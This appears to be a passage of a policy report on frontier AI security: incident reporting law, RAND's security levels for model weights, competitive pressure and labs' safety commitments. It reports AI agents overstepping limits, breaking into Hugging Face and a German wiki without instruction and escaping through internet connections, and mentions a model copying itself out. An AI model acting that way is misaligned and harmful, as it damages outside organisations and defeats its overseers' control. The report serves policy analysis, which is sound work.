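Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the attack. The Next Web points out a possible gap, because the reporting duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the prototype that did most of the damage. This objection would be stronger if the prototype had acted alone, but GPT-5.6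 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had also sent it a report on the wiki incident, but would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only after Reuters began asking about it. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act does not clearly specify how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

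By October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their models' attacks on outside organisations. It had found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the companies answer in full, the AI Office could learn why safeguards were missing, although it may not be able to publish what it learns.

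Arnold and Llerena recommend that laws cover theft of models and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and that developers report less urgent incidents at regular intervals. They also warn that a company required to report only what its own risk assessments find has a reason to make them less thorough. Voluntary disclosure also gives companies a reason to reveal less, because those that reveal the most attract the most criticism.

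### What securities filings can add

US securities rules produce public reports, but they exist to protect investors. They did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not yet have publicly traded shares when their incidents of spring and summer 2026 happened. They do apply to Google, Microsoft and Meta, but an incident that is serious for these companies' AI research may be too small to matter to investors in the whole company, particularly if it affects no customers.

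Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration document for a share offering. The company filed the document publicly in October. Such a document must describe the main risks to the business, including security risks if they are important enough. But US accounting rules do not require companies to report security spending separately, and it is usually spread across research, computing and staff costs.

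Even a published security budget could be misleading. The product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security and related work in April 2026 were already on the payroll, so the move would hardly have changed its total spending on staff. Anthropic also paused other projects, but accountants do not record delay as security spending. If Anthropic's figure included those engineers and another developer's covered only its security department, the two would not be comparable.

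### Comparisons that could isolate competitive pressure

Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies, or the same company at different times, where the main difference is the amount of pressure. For example, if haste weakens security, a developer should make more security mistakes in the weeks before a launch than in other weeks.

Such a study would have to use the date each security gap opened. Microsoft's faulty storage link, for example, was almost three years old when Wiz found it during the rush to release chatbots. A study that used the date of discovery would wrongly place the mistake in a period of intense competition.

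It would also need many more cases than the public record contains. Suppose the four weeks before launches make up a quarter of the year, and mistakes are twice as common in those weeks as in the rest of the year. About 40% of mistakes would then fall in those weeks, compared with 25% if launches made no difference. Researchers would need roughly 70 dated mistakes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. This report has discussed about 20 cases so far, and few have a known start date.

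Launches are also busy at companies with no close rivals. To separate the effects of competition from those of ordinary deadlines, researchers could compare launches that a company brought forward after a rival's announcement with launches that kept their original dates. If mistakes increased only before the hurried launches, competition would be a much more likely cause.

A rival's surprise release gives researchers another way to measure the effect of competition, because companies cannot prepare for it. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 put more pressure on developers of similar language models than on, say, companies that make AI for medical scans. Suppose the language-model developers took an average of five days to install urgent security updates before the release and nine days after it, while the medical companies went from five days to six. If both groups' delays would have changed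 by the same amount without the release, then the release added three days to the language-model developers' average.

That condition might not hold, because DeepSeek's release also led OpenAI to speed up its efforts against spying. The release therefore increased both the pressure to move quickly and the fear of theft. The comparison would measure the combined effect, which is useful for judging whether competition harms security overall but would not show how large each effect was. Researchers could learn more by separating safeguards that slow research from those that do not, since haste should mainly affect the first kind.

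Researchers can also test whether developers take more risks after falling behind, as participants in the experiment did. Simply comparing leading developers with those behind them would be unreliable, because a leader may have more money, better staff or older computer systems. Following each developer as its position changes would be better. Independent rankings of models now change every few weeks, so a few years could provide many such changes.

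Counting breaches would be misleading because a company that takes the lead also becomes a more attractive target, so it could suffer more breaches even as its security improved. Researchers should instead measure things the company controls, such as how long it takes to cancel a leaked key, how many releases skip a security review and how many staff have access to weights. These measures also provide far more data than breaches do, which makes small differences easier to detect.

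Most of that information is inside the companies. Outsiders can collect some of it by running the same scans on every developer at regular intervals, but they cannot see a postponed review or an e-mail about a launch date. Regulators could ask for more. California's form does not require developers to explain when a weakness arose or why a safeguard was missing. New York's new office can write additional reporting rules, so it could add both questions before developers file their first reports in 2027. It could then compare the answers with launch dates without naming any company.

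## What it would take to protect model weights

The theft of a frontier model's weights could harm outsiders more than any publicly known breach has. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have emerged since. The closest cases in 2026 were the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, with no sign that anyone copied the model, and the breach at Fireworks, which affected some customers' incomplete models. The earlier leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model did not involve a break-in.

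This record is weak evidence that weights are safe, because the most capable thieves are the hardest to notice. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model, and that such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. The lack of any public report would then lower the 30% only to 28%. If the chance of becoming public were 90% instead, the lack of a report would lower it to 4%.

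Developers have some chance of noticing the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A leading model takes up terabytes, so a thief who sends it out quickly creates an unusual amount of outgoing traffic. Thieves can make detection less likely by copying the weights slowly, carrying them out on a drive or finding a second copy that the developer guards less carefully. The absence of a reported theft is therefore better evidence that none happened if the developer controls and records all its outgoing traffic.

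### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each group corresponds to a security level, which a system reaches if it can probably stop that group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

- SL1 should stop amateurs, including people who try the same attack on thousands of targets at once. A developer can get most of the way with multifactor logins, access logs and ordinary commercial security products.
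- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no special interest in this developer. The developer keeps weights only on its servers, encrypts them, tracks every copy and pays outsiders to test its defences. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. An attacker has to get through two independent layers of security.
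- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and chips keep the weights encrypted even while a model is running. There are four independent layers.
- SL5 should stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The developer stores weights on a network with no outside connection, supervises everyone who goes near them and has eight independent layers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

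The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, much of the money spent on SL5 would be wasted. RAND presents its lists as a rough guide, so a developer could complete the SL4 list and still lose its weights to an attack that SL4 is meant to stop.

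Published estimates of how long it takes to reach each level are also rough. RAND considers the SL1 measures easy to adopt. The time needed to reach SL2 and SL3 depends largely on where a developer starts. SL4 may require changes to how data centres are built, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that drafted the SL5 standard, began work in March 2025 and hopes to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Bengio and colleagues agree that some improvements could come fairly quickly, but that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

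Outsiders have only informal assessments of developers' security levels. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she has regular contact with developers' security teams but also a reason to stress how far developers still have to go. The 2026 assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, which suggests that neither had moved far beyond her estimate, although the assessors may have used different tests.

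The first draft of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft asks for major changes in how developers work and says that new evidence could change the requirements.

### The measures that slow research most

RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Almost nobody has published figures for this harm, so most of the numbers below are illustrations.

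Some of RAND's experts said that weights cannot be secure unless a developer limits access to the low tens of people. Others considered this unnecessary or impossible. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or having their account hijacked by someone who does. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 39% with 500 people and 3% with 30.

Letting only a small group copy the weights would have fixed the problem that William Saunders described at OpenAI, where he said hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4. This would also make it harder for a foreign state to recruit someone able to copy them. But researchers would have to wait for colleagues to run their experiments, unless the developer built software that let them use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND thinks such software could greatly reduce the conflict between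 security and productivity.

Developers would also have to vet this group carefully. Thiergart argues that US government clearances are too slow for the AI industry, which employs many people who are not US citizens, and that strictly separating teams, as is common in secret government work, would reduce productivity too much. The SL5 standard instead has five tiers of private vetting, and the top two include interviews with the employee and referees. The standard leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough.

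Under the SL5 standard, two authorised people must approve any critical operation on the weights. A lone thief would need an accomplice, and an intruder with one stolen account would need a second one. If Larkfield's staff made 200 requests a day and each took the second person five minutes, approvals would take about 17 hours of work a day, or two full-time jobs. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but delays while staff wait for approval could cost much more than the approvers' wages. The safeguard fails if busy approvers stop reading the requests.

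**Limits on outgoing data.** A developer can install hardware that physically prevents data from leaving faster than a set rate. This works even if nobody notices the intruder, because the weights are so much larger than most of what researchers need to send out. If Larkfield's model takes up two terabytes, different limits would have these effects:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Text that could leave each second |
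|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | About 200 million words |
| 100 megabits per second | About 2 days | About 2 million words |
| 1 megabit per second | About 6 months | About 20,000 words |
| 100 kilobits per second | About 5 years | About 2,000 words |

A research team could probably work within a limit of 20,000 words a second, but a popular chatbot could not. A thief who accepted a slightly worse copy could also compress the model to a quarter of its size, which would cut the time needed from six months to about six weeks. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

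The limit would hinder theft over the network however the thief got in, whether through a supplier, a stolen password or an unknown software flaw. It would also hinder an AI model that tried to copy itself out. But it could prevent developers from training one model in several data centres at once, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this problem among their main open questions. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that couriers could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day.

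At SL5, the whole research network has no connection to the outside world, and the most sensitive weights sit in a further isolated area within it. Nobody can write code interactively in that inner area, and every program must pass testing and be signed before it can be used there. If this took an hour each time, a researcher who normally tried 20 small changes a day could try about eight. The standard reduces this slowdown by letting researchers experiment more freely in the rest of the isolated network.

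The buildings need radio shielding, double doors that admit one person at a time, and a ban on phones. These precautions matter because, as RAND points out, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a device. Existing AI chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer around them for protection, and chip makers usually leave physical attacks out of the threats they plan for.

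In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure includes building the AI facilities themselves, some of which developers would need anyway. The extra cost of security is therefore smaller, but Nevo does not say how much smaller.

Isolation from the internet would have closed many of the routes used in publicly known breaches. OpenAI's agents escaped through internet connections in July and September 2026, and the malicious TanStack packages also arrived over the internet. But isolation conflicts with selling a model to the public, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could serve customers at SL5 at all. A company that depends on sales may have to choose between keeping its best model off the market and protecting it less well than it could. That choice is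 much harder when a rival is selling something similar.

RAND's SL5 measures include writing software in-house or getting it only from extremely reliable sources. The newer standard adds inspections for tampering and requires two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. A developer would also have to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, but no current method does this reliably against a skilled attacker.

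Careful vetting of suppliers would help against breaches like those at LiteLLM, Mercor and Fireworks' cloud provider. Nobody has published how much money or time this would take. A developer would probably lose access to many young suppliers, at least until they improved, and would have to build some tools itself while its rivals bought them.

These five measures do little to protect a developer's research methods. For example, a limit on data transfer that makes copying the weights take six months would still let a thousand pages of notes out in seconds. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal knowledge of such methods, and a person can pass some of it on in a short conversation. The intruder who read OpenAI's employee forum in 2023 and the engineer who copied Google's files took this kind of information.

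### Why competition matters most at the higher levels

A developer has to start paying for SL4 and SL5 years before it knows whether it will need them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both improved their security within months of deciding to, by moving staff, closing connections and pausing other work. But they could not have added a security feature to chips they had already installed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers must influence chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

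Suppose that in January 2027 Larkfield trains a model whose theft would be disastrous, and only then starts building a secure facility, which will take three years. Until the facility opens in 2030, Larkfield must either stop using the model or run it with weaker protection. If it trains a new model every two months, it will have trained 18 more by then. A company whose rivals could overtake it within months has good reason to spend its money on the next model instead of a building that opens in three years.

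Nevo describes a race to the bottom, in which a developer that invests heavily in security falls behind those that do not. He also gives an example of harm to others, in which a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in an AI model for use in a future war. The developer's profits would be unaffected in peacetime.

Some of RAND's requirements are directly about priorities. At SL4, preventing leaks comes before other company goals, and the security team does not have to compromise with other departments. At SL5, security usually comes before keeping the service running. A developer with that policy would be unlikely to resume its hacking tests two days after finding signs of an intruder, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

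Competition is not the only plausible reason developers have not gone beyond SL3. According to Nevo, no facility can both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from the most capable states. Even without rivals, a developer could not have reached SL5 by now just by spending more.

The SL5 Task Force tries to get around the problem through early preparation. Developers would design the buildings and chips now so that they could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This preparation costs money but barely slows research, so competition should discourage it less. Deciding to switch would still be difficult, because the delays to research begin then. Six months is also a long time to leave a dangerous model exposed.

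### How much a thief would gain

Competition makes weights more valuable, and so more worth protecting. OpenAI's tighter controls after DeepSeek's release show that developers respond to this, and a large enough loss from theft can justify even a slow safeguard. But SL3 should stop the industrial spies a rival might hire. Rivalry therefore gives a developer a strong reason to reach SL3 and a weaker one to go further, since a state that wants a model for its own intelligence work may never compete for the developer's customers.

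That could change if AI takes over much of AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the value of the most advanced models to come from speeding up their developer's own work, and less from sales. A rival with a stolen copy could then use it to improve its own models and perhaps overtake the developer. The developer would have much more to lose from theft, so its interest in security would be closer to society's.

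A thief also gains less if a similar model will soon be free to download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were about a year behind the best closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's embrace of such models is narrowing its gap with the United States. If an open-weight model will match Larkfield's in eight months, a thief gains at most an eight-month head start. A head start that short may not be worth a $1 billion operation, and it limits the harm to Larkfield and outsiders.

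Eight months could still matter a great deal for some abilities. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos to give defenders a head start, and anyone who stole the model could have used it during that period. The one-year estimate is also an average over 39 tests of publicly known models, so the gap may be larger for hacking or for unreleased models.

Free alternatives don't prevent sabotage. Thiergart considers sabotage the main reason to keep improving security even if China catches up, because two evenly matched rivals would each have a strong incentive to damage the other's models or training data. Many of the measures that stop people from copying weights also prevent tampering.

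Distillation is another substitute for theft. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts might have looked like those of ordinary heavy users. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

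The US government has since made broader accusations. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the joint advisory of three US agencies in September also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied such accusations and said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports.

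The accusations, if right, are modest evidence that these companies do not have the weights of the models they copied. A company that could run Claude on its own computers would have little need for thousands of fake accounts. A Chinese intelligence agency could still have stolen weights and kept them to itself. Distillation is also easier to detect than theft, because the developer can check its own customer records. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how much more common distillation is than theft.

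Because distillation is cheap, commercial rivals should be less willing to risk a break-in. New flaws may make distillation even cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes one at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's written reasoning from one model to another. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities and requires access to the model, so it can't replace stealing a model that the developer keeps to itself, which may be the most dangerous kind to lose.

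### Changing the incentive

Governments could reduce what developers pay for security. Nevo proposes that the US government fund research on secure chips and software, build small test facilities, and then own full-scale SL5 data centres and run them with companies. This plan would do less to reduce delays, because a developer using a free but inconvenient facility could still fall behind a rival that didn't use one.

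Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules, to companies that reach a certain security level. This would use competition instead of working against it. If a secure data centre could open six months sooner than an ordinary one, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to build it. But the government would need a reliable way to check the level, or companies would do just enough to pass.

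Sharing threat intelligence costs much less. Governments know about attacks that developers have never heard of, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies cannot access this classified information. A developer that wrongly believes it is safe may realize its mistake if it learns that a state is trying to recruit its staff. Developers could also use the information to decide which safeguards to build first. Nevo recommends faster security clearances so that key employees can read such warnings, and quarterly tests in which intelligence agencies attack developers' systems as a hostile state would.

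The White House has considered sharing intelligence with AI companies about distillation and developing advice on how to detect it, according to RTTNews. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers much. Better intelligence helps companies act in their own interest, but it doesn't give them a reason to prevent harm to others.

Shared standards can save developers from solving the same problems separately. They can also give chip makers a single list of features to build, which helps because one developer's order may be too small to change a design. The work on SL5 shows that rivals' security staff are willing to cooperate on such standards. But a voluntary standard does not oblige any developer to accept the delays first, and each may prefer to wait.

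The most direct way to deal with that problem is through rules that bind every close rival. Suppose Larkfield and its only close rival could each adopt a safeguard that costs $1 billion and prevents an average of $2 billion in losses. If only one adopts it, the resulting delay moves $3 billion of its business to the other.

| | Rival adopts it | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield adopts it | Larkfield gains $1 billion | Larkfield loses $2 billion |
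| Larkfield does not | Larkfield gains $3 billion | No change |

Larkfield does better without the safeguard whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the rival. Both therefore go without it, although each would be $1 billion better off if both had it. A rule that applied to both would help them, even before counting the effect on outsiders. If the delay shifted less than $1 billion of business between them, each would adopt the safeguard without a rule, so the case for regulation is strongest for the safeguards that slow research most.

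Such a rule could also do harm. The biggest developers could bear large fixed costs more easily, so a rule that covered every AI company could drive out smaller competitors while protecting models not worth stealing. Applying the rule only to models above a certain level of capability would avoid much of this harm. Lawmakers would also have to decide which measures to require while experts still disagree about whether some of them work.

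The hardest problem is that a US rule would not bind developers in China. It would still cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are one another's closest rivals, and any delay it caused would matter less if the rule also stopped foreign competitors from catching up through theft. An international agreement would need a way to check that each side complied. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware that controls access to a model's weights, which is still a research goal, could one day do this by letting developers prove how they are using a model.

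## Whether developers' security commitments can be believed

Rules that bind every close rival would take a long time to agree on. Until such rules exist, outsiders depend largely on developers' security commitments. These are public promises to reach a stated standard of protection, often before training or releasing a more capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made such commitments and revised them as their models became more dangerous.

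### What makes a promise credible

A promise to take security seriously commits a company to very little, because almost nothing would count as breaking it. To make a credible promise, a company has to name which attackers it will stop and the date or event by which it will be ready. Outsiders must be able to check the promise, and the company must stand to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

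Security promises tend to become harder to keep as a release approaches. A year ahead, a developer can hire engineers and order equipment. Two weeks ahead, it can complete missing security work only by postponing the release. How much a delay would harm the developer also depends on what its rivals do, which it cannot know when it makes the promise.

Suppose Larkfield has promised to reach SL3 before it releases its next model, and the work is running eight weeks late. Delay costs $20 million a week while rivals are far behind, but $100 million a week once one of them releases a similar model. Larkfield would lose $1 billion if outsiders discovered that it had broken its promise. It could instead announce a weaker promise before the release, which would cost it $200 million in lost trust.

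| Larkfield's choice | Average cost while rivals are far behind | Average cost after a rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by eight weeks | $160 million | $800 million |
| Break the promise, with a 30% chance of discovery | $300 million | $300 million |
| Break the promise, with an auditor and a 90% chance of discovery | $900 million | $900 million |
| Weaken the promise first | $200 million | $200 million |

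Larkfield keeps its security promise while its rivals are far behind, but weakens it after a rival's release. An auditor makes the promise much harder to break secretly but does not stop Larkfield from rewriting it. A six-month delay before any weakening takes effect would help, because Larkfield would then lose less by finishing the security work.

### What the policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both base their security requirements on what a model can do. The table compares them with the policies that Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so each row gives a date. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for the protections it now applies to its most capable models.

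| Developer | Attacker covered | What triggers stronger security | Outside check | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 covers criminals and corporate spies; SL4 is only a recommendation for the whole industry | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate AI research | Yearly review of procedures; review of risk reports in some cases | No unconditional promise to meet the industry recommendations |
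| OpenAI, April 2025 | External and internal adversaries, with no RAND level | A "High" or "Critical" rating for dangerous abilities | Regular security audits, with public summaries | May relax safeguards under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the ability, from SL2 to SL4 | A "critical capability level" | No promised security audit | Its measures may depend on what other developers adopt |
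| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and others trying to copy the model, with no RAND level | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | No promised security audit | A danger that rivals' models already create may not count |

xAI said in August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its critical model information. DeepSeek had published no comparable policy by the end of 2025, so outsiders had no promise to check.

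Meta's policy had another loophole. The company promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company under competitive pressure could argue that almost any safeguard that slows it down is not commercially practicable.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, but only for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless or secretive, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it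 would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

OpenAI may weaken its own safeguard requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and publish information to support its claim to be more protective. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them.

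The argument for such clauses has some force for model weights, because a thief who wants a certain ability needs to steal only one model that has it. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights. If one of them cuts its chance to 1%, the chance that a thief gets at least one model falls from 19% to about 11%. If the other developer is careless and has a 50% chance of losing its weights, the same cut lowers the chance that a thief gets at least one model only from 55% to about 51%. The other developer's carelessness therefore roughly halves the benefit, but the benefit may hardly shrink if the careful developer has the better model.

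### How Anthropic changed its policy

In a log of its policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of its first year under the policy, which ended in October 2024. The company had finished its latest tests for dangerous abilities three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the allowed interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. None of the lapses concerned the protection of weights, but they show that Anthropic was willing to admit small failures and that a developer can loosen a deadline after missing it.

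Anthropic made the change that mattered most for weights on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic now exempted all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had or could request access to systems that process the weights, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised.

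Anthropic gave two reasons. It said the main danger at this level was that many people would use an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought they were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to get an unguarded one through theft. It also said that so few employees could steal the weights that insiders added little to the risk.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accused the company of quietly weakening its own requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. The timing supports this reading but does not prove it, since a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time would probably also notice requirements that made little sense.

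Anthropic's reasons are not fully convincing either. A single thief can give an unguarded model to many people by posting it online, as happened with LLaMA. Even a "few" employees can pose too much risk, since the small risk from each one adds up. Protecting against them slows research, so competition would be most likely to weaken this kind of requirement. No public evidence shows whether it did.

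The broader retreat came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace its own researchers, for example, it recommends industry-wide security of roughly SL4, while Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all important development work and use AI to search the logs for threats.

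Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protection, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Critics can reasonably reply that a promise is most useful in that situation, and that each developer that makes its promise conditional gives the others a reason to do the same.

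This is the most direct evidence so far that competition can weaken a security commitment, because it comes from the company's own policy. It is weaker evidence that competition harms security itself, since two months after the rewrite Anthropic began the company-wide effort that took priority over research, even though its policy did not require anything so drastic.

Anthropic now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and grades its own progress. It says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to lower them merely because it has failed to meet them. It acknowledges that the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". By April 2026, it had met its goal of starting several ambitious security projects. Starting a project is much easier than finishing it, so the goals that replaced this one will be a better test.

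Anthropic made a smaller change in July 2026. It had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. This improves security by limiting who can leak the details, but it weakens accountability because fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

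### OpenAI and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It said it did so because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, and because more laboratories were building frontier models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promised stronger requirements for showing that its safeguards were sufficient.

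The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required security controls for models rated "High". If a model was rated "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models, and raised concerns about the framework's threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

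A model's hacking ability is Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, several AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had already crossed this line. Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, also thought so on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws the models used might not cover "all severity levels".

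OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said that it was conducting a thorough review. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but did not mention the prototype that had done most of the damage. OpenAI later described Astra as its first Critical model, which implies that it had not rated the prototype Critical.

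The second condition supports the critics' case more strongly, because the agents broke into another company's servers without being told to. They met it if Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target and the attack counts as new, but OpenAI left both terms open to interpretation. A threshold is too vague to work as a promise if informed people cannot tell whether such a dramatic case meets it, even if OpenAI's own reading was honest.

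The prototype's rating made little practical difference after 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model. The dispute matters more for the earlier period, because OpenAI's own policy would have required it to stop before the attack if it had recognised the model as Critical during testing.

A similar dispute had arisen in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model with a High rating for hacking. Critics said the company had not put in place the required protections against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The framework includes that condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so each side had some support in the text.

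OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a better test of whether it keeps its promises, because the company accepted that this model might be Critical. From 7 August, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included better encryption and protection of the weights. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. If OpenAI had wanted only to appear careful, it could have chosen less demanding measures.

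OpenAI followed the wording of its promise less closely. It continued some work on Astra while still defining and introducing the new requirements, although the framework called for a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

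OpenAI also seems to have missed its aim of updating the framework first. On 18 August it still described the revision as future work, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI was still writing a framework for its new training practices. It said it was revising the framework because more capable models needed broader safeguards, especially during training. That is a good reason, but the company had promised itself the same thing 16 months earlier and had not finished in time.

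The people who apply the framework also changed that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders responsible for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) suggests that specialists who work beside the engineers may be more likely to get problems fixed, but that it becomes less clear who is responsible for declaring a model Critical.

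### Whether companies do what they promised

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to keep unreleased model weights safe. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies' public disclosures against detailed criteria based on all eight White House commitments. The average overall score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For the security of weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

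The study measures what companies disclose, so a company with excellent but secret defences would also score zero. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that weights were badly protected, but strong evidence that the public could not tell whether companies had kept this promise. That leaves little opportunity for competition to reward the companies that did.

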